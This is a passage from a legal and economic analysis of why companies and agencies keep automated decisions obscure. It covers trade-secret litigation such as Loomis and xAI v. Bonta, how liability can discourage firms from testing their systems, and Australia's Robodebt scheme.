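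Independent invention is also difficult if the insurer trained its model on records that nobody else has. Normally, a method that is hard to work out was also expensive to develop, which justifies longer protection. But the insurer collected its records while paying claims, so they cost it little, even though a newcomer could not buy them. Other large insurers have their own records and could train a similar model, perhaps with staff hired from the first company. Cofone and Strandburg's argument is therefore strongest when the owner has no competitor of similar size, or is a public agency with no competitors.

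### What courts have done with the claim

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the person who wanted the secret was Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, which rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years' imprisonment and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the company that made COMPAS would not reveal how it weighted the factors.

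The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the facts about himself that went into the scores and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. For future cases, it required a written warning to judges that, among other things, the company had invoked secrecy to avoid explaining the scores. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court ruled without seeing the tool's weights, even though neither Loomis nor the judges could have used them to compete with its maker.

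A federal court in Texas reached a different result in 2017. Houston's school district scored its teachers with software from the company SAS that estimated how much each teacher had raised pupils' test results, and it used low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS kept the method secret, and the district did not check the scores. When the teachers' union sued, the district conceded that teachers could not verify their scores, but argued that the Constitution did not entitle them to reproduce the scores to the last decimal place.

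The court replied that a score could be wrong for reasons ranging from a data entry mistake to a fault in the code. Because the software compared teachers with one another, an error in one score could change many others, so a teacher who checked only her own data would learn little. The court allowed the claim of unfair procedure to go to trial and rejected the union's other main claims. It wrote that if secret software made dismissals unfair, the remedy was to strike down the district's policy and leave SAS's trade secrets intact. The district settled that autumn and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

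Houston suggests that courts can protect people without forcing disclosure of a trade secret, by forbidding those with power over them to rely on it. That worked because the district was a public body with constitutional duties to its employees. A patient whose private insurer refuses her claim doesn't have that constitutional protection, though insurance law may give her a right to know why.

*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) concerned business records in government files. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the US Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamp payments. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and "confidential" commercial information. For decades, most courts had treated business records as confidential only if releasing them would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make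 it harder for the government to obtain such information. The lower courts found no substantial harm and ordered the department to release the figures, and a grocers' association appealed.

The Supreme Court ruled six to three for the association. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The dissenting justices would also have required proof of genuine harm to the owner's business. Under the majority's rule, a journalist seeking an insurer's test results from a federal agency's files could lose even if rivals had no use for them.

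In 2016 Congress told agencies to withhold records only if they reasonably foresee that disclosure would cause harm, but this amendment did not apply to the newspaper's older request. A federal appeals court in New York ruled in 2022 that for business records this means harm to the commercial interests of whoever supplied them. The amendment may therefore have restored part of the requirement that the Supreme Court removed.

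The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check. EU data protection law entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the credit agency argued that this logic was a trade secret.

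The court held that the customer was entitled to a plain, concise explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that requirement. Telling her how much a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough. If the agency believed that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the competing interests and decide how much she could see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would endanger a business secret was therefore incompatible with EU law.

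This procedure treats the customer differently from a rival, which the American courts did not do for Loomis or the teachers. It also takes the decision away from the party that benefits from secrecy. But the authority needs the time and expertise to judge the claim, and the customer has to pursue a case that may last years over a contract for €10 a month.

### X.AI v. Bonta

The most ambitious trade secrecy claim in AI so far concerns training data. California's AB 2013, signed in September 2024 and in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The law covers systems released since 2022 and available to the public in California, so it would probably not cover the insurer's internal claims agents, though it might cover the model they run on.

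*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics that a summary must address. They include who supplied or owns the datasets, how large they are, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain personal information or copyrighted work, how the developer cleaned them, and when it collected them. The law asks only for a "high-level summary" and accepts ranges and estimates for datasets that keep changing. It exempts certain security, aviation and defence systems. Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that it has no exception for trade secrets.

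On 29 December 2025 xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The next day it published a brief summary that it said revealed no secrets. In January it asked the court to suspend enforcement against it while the case continued. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims that the sources and sizes of xAI's datasets, and the methods used to clean them, are trade secrets.

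xAI gives legal data as an example of why sources matter. Many developers train on the websites of the courts, but one that also uses a less obvious collection may end up with a better model, and a rival who learned of the collection could simply go and get it. The size of a dataset would help a rival see what it lacked. The company also described its precautions, including confidentiality agreements and access that expires when a project ends.

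xAI argued from this that the law violated the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. Its bolder claim was that forced publication is itself a taking, because the property in a secret consists entirely of the right to exclude others. Hattingh knew of no one who had won with that argument. xAI also argued, more conventionally, that the law interfered with its property so heavily that it amounted to a taking. Courts assess such claims by weighing the owner's loss, the purpose of the rule, and whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret.

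The leading precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), about safety data that a pesticide maker had to give the government. The Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property, but it thought disclosure could be a taking only if the company had submitted the data while the statute promised confidentiality. A company that submits data knowing the government may publish them has accepted that condition.

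The timing in xAI's case helps both sides. The company began developing models in the spring of 2023, well before the law existed, and it cannot undo Grok's release. But Hattingh argues that no tradition protected summaries of AI training data, and that a company entering a new industry should have expected regulation.

xAI also argued that the law compelled it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment. American courts test such laws with different degrees of strictness. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wanted, the state must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly fitted to it. Rules about commercial speech usually face intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest and restrict speech no more than necessary. Some requirements to state plain, uncontroversial facts face a more lenient test. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge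 to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, warned that xAI's attempt to narrow this lenient test could also threaten disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental law. Finally, xAI complained that the law was too vague, because it did not define "dataset" or explain how detailed a summary had to be.

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he agreed that xAI could sue because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, and he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, and it conceded in its complaint that many AI companies used overlapping data. Fisher Phillips' *Court Upholds California AI Transparency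 Law, Rejecting X.AI's Trade Secret Defense* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading".

On the speech claim, the judge said the law probably regulated commercial speech, because it gave people information for choosing between AI products. He applied intermediate scrutiny and concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, which is less than the likelihood of success an injunction requires. According to PPC Land, he found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from its training data, but he left open whether the law demanded more than necessary. He was not persuaded that "dataset" was too vague, since xAI used the word throughout its complaint.

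Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stressed that the ruling did not decide that the law was constitutional. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard argument on 18 November. Atkins's *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026) reported that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case. But according to Popular AI, one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

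The same appeals court had given a mixed answer to that question nine days earlier. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but blocked reporting rules on emissions elsewhere in their supply chains and on the financial risks they face from climate change. A summary of a developer's own training data looks closer to the first kind of report, although much of the data comes from other people.

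At the end of November 2026, the district court had paused its proceedings and xAI still had to comply with the law. No Ninth Circuit ruling had appeared by the start of December. A decision on the injunction would leave the main constitutional questions open, but it could still weaken other AI disclosure laws, depending on how strictly the judges decide to review them. Legal experts cited in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry about this outcome.

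OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries of their training data without suing, which is California's best defence of its law. Sokhansanj argues that if the state accepts these summaries, xAI will struggle to show that compliance reveals anything valuable. But the summaries also show how little the law demands. Popular AI describes OpenAI's as grouping data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. An illustrator cannot find out from that whether a model trained on her drawings, so a summary that protects every secret may be too vague to help the people it is for.

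### The best case for secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest when knowledge is much harder to find than to copy. A developer may test a hundred sources of data to discover the three that improve its model, and a rival who reads their names avoids testing the other ninety-seven. Patents offer little help, because a list of good sources is hardly an invention. Even if the insurer could patent its claims method, it would struggle to prove that a rival was using it, since the rival's operation is hidden too. In its reply brief to the appeals court, xAI argued that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

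Disclosure also cannot be undone, whereas a court that wrongly protects a secret can order its disclosure later. Regulators and auditors may leak what they see or go to work for a competitor. A company that expects this may record less, avoid the market, or abandon an improvement, as the insurer did in the invented example.

Rebecca Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) answers part of this case by comparing criminal trials with commercial lawsuits. When two companies sue each other, even direct competitors, judges routinely let one side examine the other's secrets under an order not to use them for anything else. Wexler argues that a defendant facing prison, who is unlikely to compete with a software company, should not get less access. She therefore opposes a special privilege to withhold trade secrets in criminal cases. Such orders address the fear of leaks, and courts already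 trust them in riskier situations, but her argument covers only people who are already in court.

In *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* (2021), Charles Tait Graves and Sonia Katyal argue that companies have learned to stop inquiries by calling sensitive or embarrassing information a trade secret or confidential. They would keep the protection but want courts to distinguish cases where disclosure would help competitors from cases where it would not and the public has a strong interest in the facts. Judge Bernal partly drew this distinction by demanding specifics from xAI. *Argus Leader* made the distinction harder to draw, because an owner's habit of keeping something private can now matter more than any harm from its release.

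Cofone and Strandburg question whether secrecy encourages the right innovation. Markets reward good inventions only if buyers can judge quality, and buyers often cannot judge the quality of a decision-making system. If the insurer's software cheaply refuses valid claims and nobody outside can tell, secrecy rewards the insurer for making the software better at refusing them. Cofone and Strandburg add that a company can often recover its costs without secrecy, through a head start, patents or copyright, and that it can publish a system's error rates without revealing its design.

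Their point about error rates seems to me the strongest, because it separates what rivals want from what patients need. Their alternatives to secrecy are less convincing for in-house systems, where copying is hard to detect. They cite studies in which better patent disclosure led to more follow-on innovation, but a patent holder keeps exclusive rights after publishing, and the insurer would not keep any. Neither side has measured how much innovation an AI owner would abandon if it had to explain its operation.

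### Secrets that the public paid for

The innovation argument is weakest for systems built with public money. New York City assigns pupils to schools with a matching algorithm that combines priority rules with random numbers. According to Cofone and Strandburg, officials cite trade secrecy among their reasons for keeping parts of the process from parents. But the city does not compete with other school systems for customers, and taxpayers have already paid for the algorithm, so the city has no investment to recover through secrecy.

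Cofone and Strandburg extend this to systems that an agency commissions from a private company, because the developer can include the cost of innovation in its price. The contract can also require the company to release information, which costs less to negotiate before signing than afterwards. A company has a better claim to secrecy when it sells a largely finished product to many agencies and would lose sales if a competitor copied it.

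COMPAS and Houston's scoring software were commercial products of this kind, so their makers had more to protect than New York's school officials do. But Loomis could have examined the weights under a court order without giving them to another software company.

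## Does fear of liability stop firms from testing and keeping records?

A court can't order an insurer to hand over a record that doesn't exist. Trade secrecy protects what a company already knows about its operation, but a company that expects plaintiffs to use its knowledge against it can also avoid learning more, by skipping a test or telling its researchers to leave a question alone. It can also delete its messages every night. This is worse for outsiders than secrecy, because a leak, a lawsuit or a new law may still reveal a hidden test result years later.

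### When not knowing is cheaper

Suppose the insurer is about to move its claims agents to a new AI model. There is a 30% chance that the model misreads one kind of medical note, which would make the agents refuse valid claims. The delayed treatment would do patients 20 million worth of harm. A test costs 1 million and would certainly reveal the defect, and a repair costs 4 million and would prevent all the harm. These figures are invented, like those in the earlier examples.

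If the insurer did not know about the fault in its model, few patients will connect their refusals to the fault, and those who sue will have little evidence, so the insurer pays for 10% of the harm. If it knew and did nothing, patients can prove their case with its own test report, and it pays for 60%.

Without the test, the expected harm is 0.3 × 20 = 6 million, of which the insurer expects to pay 0.6 million. The test costs the insurer 1 million at the start. If the test finds the defect, the insurer will repair it for 4 million, because leaving it would cost 12 million. Testing therefore has an expected cost of 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2 million. This is more than the 0.6 million the insurer expects to pay without the test, so it does not test, even though testing would cut society's expected loss from 6 million to 2.2 million.

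The insurer would refuse the test even if it were free, because the repairs afterward would cost 1.2 million on average, twice what it expects to pay if it doesn't test.

If the law dropped the extra penalty for knowing about a defect, so that the insurer paid a tenth of the harm either way, it still would not test. If someone gave it the test result, it would leave the defect alone, because paying 2 million is cheaper than repairing it for 4 million. The insurer repairs the defects it finds because of the extra penalty, and it avoids the test because it pays so little for harm from defects it doesn't know about.

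| Share of the harm the insurer pays | Its expected cost without a test | Its expected cost with a test | What it does | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% if it did not know, 60% if it did | 0.6 | 2.2 | Does not test | 6 |
| 10% either way | 0.6 | 1.6 | Does not test | 6 |
| 60% either way | 3.6 | 2.2 | Tests and repairs | 2.2 |
| 100% either way | 6 | 2.2 | Tests and repairs | 2.2 |

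If the insurer were fully liable whether or not it knew about the harm, it would choose to test, because its costs would be the same as society's. In this example, partial liability would also be enough if it covered more than 2.2/6, or about 37%, of the harm when the insurer hadn't tested.

Increasing a company's share of liability won't make it test if it cannot pay the damages. An insurer with only 6 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss from not testing is at most 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 million, and it chooses not to test even under full liability.

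### Three models of avoiding knowledge

The example is a simple case of a problem economists have studied since the 1990s. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, compared two legal rules. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. It therefore keeps the whole saving when learning about a risk helps it prevent harm, which gives it the right incentive to learn.

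Under negligence, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so its incentive to learn depends on what the court counts as reasonable. An insurer can plead ignorance if the court asks only whether it acted reasonably given what it knew. That defence fails if the court also asks whether a reasonable insurer would have run the test. In the example, a reasonable insurer would have, because the test costs 1 million and saves an average of 4.8 million in harm after the cost of repairs.

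Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) examines what happens when a firm's efforts to stop its employees from breaking the law also supply evidence against the firm. Suppose employees commit ten frauds a year, each harming the public by 1 million. The government detects one in five and fines the firm 1 million for each, so the firm pays 2 million a year. Monitoring software would deter three of the frauds, but its records would let the government detect 60% of the other seven. The harm would fall from 10 million to 7 million, but the fines would rise from 2 million to 4.2 million, so a firm that counts only the fines will not install the software.

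A higher fine makes this worse. At 5 million per detected fraud, a firm without monitoring pays 10 million a year, which matches the harm, but a firm with monitoring pays 21 million. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, proposed a high penalty that drops for firms that monitor, investigate and report. The reduced penalty should still equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. In the example, a firm without monitoring would pay 5 million per detected fraud and a firm with monitoring about 1.67 million. Monitoring would then cut the firm's yearly bill from 10 million to 7 million, so the software would be worth buying at any price up to 3 million. Some safe harbours follow similar reasoning, reducing a firm's liability if it takes certain steps.

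Arlen and Kraakman thought plain strict liability was most plausible where a firm's agents share its interests or do as they are told. The insurer's AI agents fit this description. The insurer has no dishonest employees to catch, and if it had to pay for all the harm its instructions caused, it would change the instructions. But liability can still discourage it from keeping records. If the insurer counts its past wrongful refusals, it produces the figure that patients' lawyers need, which raises its chance of paying for refusals it can no longer prevent.

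A rule that forces firms to publish their test results can also discourage testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm reveals a good result and keeps quiet about a bad one. As in Dye's model, silence does not prove that the result was bad, because the firm may not have tested. If disclosure is compulsory, a firm that tests must reveal bad results too, so it gains less from testing.

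Suppose a product is worth 20 to every buyer, and its expected harm to the buyer is either 0 or 10, with equal probability. Buyers pay 20 if a test shows no expected harm, 10 if it shows an expected harm of 10, and 15 if they know that the firm has not tested. If firms must disclose test results, a firm that tests receives either 20 or 10, an average of 15. It would receive the same without testing, so it has no reason to pay for a test.

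Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and half of all firms test. The firms that disclose nothing are a mix of untested firms and firms with bad results, so buyers pay them about 13.3. A firm that tests receives 20 if the result is good and 13.3 if it is bad, so testing raises its expected price by about 3.3. Firms will test if it costs them less than that.

This example exaggerates the effect. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, testing keeps some value under compulsory disclosure because a firm can adjust its price to the result. Unlike in the example, the information also helps society, because people can avoid products that are too dangerous for them. Either rule can be better in the model, since compulsory disclosure makes firms share more of what they know but learn less than they would under voluntary disclosure. Under strict liability the two rules give the same outcome, because buyers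 who will be fully compensated do not need to know the risk, and the price already reflects it.

The chilling effect depends on a firm's freedom not to test. Polinsky and Shavell write that compulsory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly control how much firms test. They doubt that it can, because regulators do not know enough, and the testing requirements they cite are narrow. American bicycle makers must test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes but need not test whether the smoke is toxic.

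### The argument about frontier developers

Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of such lawsuits discourages companies that develop the most capable AI models from investigating and disclosing the models' risks. A developer that studies a risk can cite its diligence in court, but its records may also help plaintiffs prove that the model caused the harm. The records may also show that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation.

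Fear of liability also tempts makers of many other dangerous products not to test them, but regulators can order those companies to test and report. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, can require tests of chemicals. Ramakrishnan thinks the temptation is stronger in AI because developers have no comparable regulator. It also matters more in AI, since society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models might do. He acknowledges that market pressure alone gives companies a reason not to look for bad news.

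He doubts that strict liability would solve this. Evidence of fault would still increase punitive damages, and juries would probably still award more for pain and suffering when a company had behaved badly. Strict liability could even make a developer more eager to avoid evidence about what caused a harm. Suppose, for example, that a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. If it keeps the weights and sells access instead, it can log how people use the model, and those logs make it easier for a victim of a cyberattack to show that the model played a part. If it publishes the weights, there may be no such logs. Under negligence, the company must weigh the advantage of having no logs against the risk that a jury will find publication careless, but under strict liability it can ignore that risk because carelessness is irrelevant.

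The invented example assumes that the insurer's share of the harm is fixed, but a company can also reduce its share by making the harm hard to trace. A rule of full liability then covers only the harm that victims can link to the company.

Ramakrishnan's evidence comes mainly from lawsuits over toxic substances and other dangerous products, but the early AI cases he cites suggest that testing also has value in court. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, is suing OpenAI over his conversations with its chatbot, alleging that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that it publishes the results. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that defended itself by claiming that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour.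 In each case he found, the developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that documenting safety work reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. They draw on nuclear security research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of how a company manages risk can lower its liability and make insurance easier to get. This evidence reflects what people in the field expect, and it comes from an industry with strict licensing.

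Both arguments could be right, but about different companies or different tests at the same company. A developer gains from running a test and keeping the report if it expects to pass, but may gain from skipping the test if it suspects a costly defect. The tests most informative to outsiders would then be the most likely to be missing.

### Google's messages and Meta's research

Google kept its staff from creating some records and deleted others. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts* reports that, starting in 2008, Google deleted employees' chat messages after 24 hours unless someone changed the setting, and continued to do so after receiving a notice to preserve evidence.

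Google's "Communicate with Care" training told employees to add a lawyer to emails on sensitive issues so that the company could claim legal privilege, the right to keep communications with one's lawyer out of court. Google's lawyers at first withheld tens of thousands of records as privileged, then had to produce them after a review found that they were not. The company also advised staff to avoid terms such as "market share" and "dominance". Judge Mehta concluded that Google had trained its employees "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence".

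This is strong evidence because a judge reached these findings after a trial, but it concerns what people wrote down about business strategy and does not show that Google stopped testing anything. The judge also found enough other evidence to rule against Google despite the missing records. An owner of AI agents could apply the same policy more easily than Google, which had to train thousands of people to be careful about what they wrote. The insurer could set its agents' logs to be deleted after a day.

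The evidence about Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is closer to the insurer's choice about testing, but it is disputed. Six current and former researchers alleged in 2025 that company lawyers had screened, changed and sometimes blocked studies of child safety in its virtual reality products. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, testified before a Senate committee that September. In his later answers to written questions, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, he wrote that lawyers told him some studies could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the knowledge. He wrote that lawyers also required changes to other studies so that they would collect less incriminating data and, with rare exceptions, edited the results in his reports.

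Meta denies this. According to Sattizahn's answers, the company says that its lawyers never edit results and that it has approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. It said some data was deleted because of privacy laws on children under 13. Sattizahn replied that those laws did not apply, because the researchers had interviewed a parent and collected nothing that identified the child. According to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025), a Meta spokeswoman called the allegations a "predetermined and false narrative" based on selected examples.

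The researchers' account deserves weight because they made sworn declarations and supplied thousands of pages of documents, although they chose the documents. The figure of 180 studies does not settle the dispute, because Sattizahn says that he and his fellow whistleblowers carried out many of those studies, and his complaint is about what the lawyers kept out of them. It is unclear how far fear of liability explains the lawyers' behaviour. The researchers trace the stricter review to 2021, when former employee Frances Haugen leaked internal research and Congress began to ask questions, so Meta may have feared bad publicity or new laws as much as lawsuits.

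One of Sattizahn's claims closely matches the invented example. He wrote that a research director told him Meta did not invest more in finding out users' ages because it would then probably have to remove many accounts. The US children's privacy law applies to a service aimed at a general audience only when the company actually knows a user is under 13, so a company that learns this takes on duties it would not otherwise have.

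### A duty to test in New York City

New York City tried to make testing and publication compulsory. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain hiring or promotion software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. The audit compares how often the software selects people of each sex and race. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's impact ratio is 24/30, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American discrimination law has long treated a ratio below 0.8 as suspicious.

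For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own software does. When these documents are missing, a visitor to the website cannot tell whether the employer has no such software, has decided that the law does not apply, or is ignoring it. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

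Nearly all the audits found in the study reported impact ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results could also have stopped using the software or decided that the law did not cover them. An employer that posts a low ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim. If it posts nothing and the city finds out, it can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

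In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City's consumer and worker protection agency enforced the city's law on automated hiring tools. The agency had checked 32 employers and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors checked the same employers and found at least 17 possible cases. The agency had received only two complaints in two years, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about such tools did not reach the right office.

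This evidence shows that employers risked little by staying silent, but not that fear of lawsuits kept them silent. Some may never have heard of the law, and others may have skipped the audit to save money because nobody was checking. The city also had no list of employers that used the software, so it could not know where to look.

### Rules that punish ignorance

Negligence law can penalise a company for what it failed to find out. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver, which could have picked up a storm warning. Most tugs did not carry one, but the court held that going without was careless, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. The same reasoning could apply to AI. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical developer that releases a model without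 carefully evaluating how people might misuse it, and a criminal who then uses the model to write a damaging computer worm. The paper suggests the developer could plausibly be liable under existing law, but stresses that courts have decided little about general-purpose AI.

A plaintiff who proves that a company should have tested must also show that the test would have prevented her injury. If the insurer never tested its new model, a patient would have to persuade the court that a test would have found the defect and that the insurer would have repaired it. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement. In one well-known American case, an appeals court held that a judge or jury may infer causation if a careless act made a certain kind of accident more likely and such an accident then happened.

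Ramakrishnan also wants courts to adopt a rule that many states apply to defective products. If a model had clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to harm himself, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. The company would then gain less by having no records, because the injured person would not need them and the company might need them to defend itself. But the rule would help little against the insurer, because a single wrongful refusal looks much like a correct one, and the errors become visible only when someone counts them across many cases.

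Courts can also punish a company for destroying records by telling the jury to assume that they were unfavourable. For lost electronic records, US federal courts have since 2015 allowed this only if the company intended to deprive the other side of them. Parties rarely seek penalties for lost evidence. Emery Lee of the Federal Judicial Center, which does research for the US courts, examined civil cases filed in 2007 and 2008 and found that a party had asked for such a penalty in 0.15% of them. The sample includes many small cases with few documents and predates the 2015 rule, so the figure is only a rough guide.

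Three federal judges have considered Google's deleted chats. Mehta declined to penalise the company because he could rule against it without doing so, but he warned that it might not be so lucky next time. Judge Leonie Brinkema did much the same in an online advertising case in April 2025. In the games company Epic's case over Google's app store, Judge James Donato told the jury in December 2023 that it could infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google, and the jury found for Epic.

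Even the penalty for destroying records applies only to records that existed. A court can infer that a deleted chat contained something damaging, but it can't draw that inference in the same way from a study that a lawyer stopped before it began. An insurer that understood these rules would keep the test reports it had and be careful about which tests it ordered.

Making the insurer pay for all the harm, whatever it knew, would remove most of that temptation, but it might leave outsiders with less information. Ramakrishnan discusses research by Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, who argue that negligence cases bring out information because plaintiffs must investigate what the company did and why. If a patient could win without proving fault, her lawyer would have less reason to demand the insurer's internal emails and test results. Ramakrishnan thinks many lawyers would still look for evidence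 in the hope of winning punitive damages. However, most cases settle before trial, and a patient who had already received full compensation would have little reason to publicize what her lawyer found.

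## Why do government agencies keep their automated decisions obscure?

Government officials keep automated decisions obscure mostly to protect their budgets and reputations. Many of an insurer's reasons for silence do not apply to an agency, which has no rivals to copy its methods and no customers to lose.

### What an agency loses by explaining

Suppose, using invented figures, that a benefits agency tells 10,000 people to repay 1,000 each, and 4,000 of them owe nothing. If the notice gives only the amount, 400 of the 4,000 contest it and win, so the agency collects 9.6 million. If the notice also shows the calculation, 3,000 of them see the mistake and win, so the agency collects 7 million. The 2.6 million the agency loses stays with people who never owed it, so the only cost to society is the staff time for 2,600 extra reviews, or 260,000 at 100 each.

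Although no official would have kept the 2.6 million, someone has to explain the shortfall to a minister if the finance ministry has already budgeted for savings of 9 million. A notice without an explanation avoids that conversation, and the agency loses nothing when people pay debts they do not owe.

Cofone and Strandburg observe that officials also worry most about mistakes that attract blame. A clear explanation can expose a mistake over someone's benefits and lead to an appeal, a complaint or a newspaper story.

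Agencies also give two reasons that sound less self-serving. They say that the software belongs to a vendor whose contract protects its secrets, as with the scoring software that Houston's school district bought from SAS, and that claimants would use an explanation to cheat.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the scheme known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The software divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that the report was right, and demanded repayment from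 anyone who did not.

A woman who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, would correctly report no income while claiming. But her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would count A$1,000 as undeclared income for every fortnight she was on benefits. To clear herself, she would have to find old payslips, which could date back to 2010.

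The software used no machine learning and did what its designers intended. Anyone could have followed the arithmetic, but officials withheld the fact that averaging was probably unlawful.

Lawyers at a second department, Social Services, had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found that the proposal put to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The committee approved the proposal as a budget measure. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission and concluded that one of them, Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they were preparing the proposal.

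By the end of 2016 people were complaining publicly about false debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, opened an inquiry. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, left the 2014 advice out of the department's response to the Ombudsman's first request. The Ombudsman later received the advice with an explanation that it concerned a different proposal, which the Royal Commission found Wilson knew to be false. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme complied with the law, a conclusion the deception only partly excuses. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports that the Royal Commission criticised the acting Ombudsman for not seeking outside legal advice and found that his report gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy".

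The departments also kept legal advice from each other. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, Social Services did not pass on critical advice it received from the law firm Clayton Utz in August 2018. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told Human Services that it had no proper legal basis for debts founded only on averages. Human Services waited six weeks before telling Social Services.

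The government stopped raising such debts that November. It had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). In 2020 it agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement, mostly refunds and cancelled debts, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million. The refunds returned money the government had taken, but the fear and distress that witnesses described to the Royal Commission, and the years of legal work, were losses that benefited nobody.

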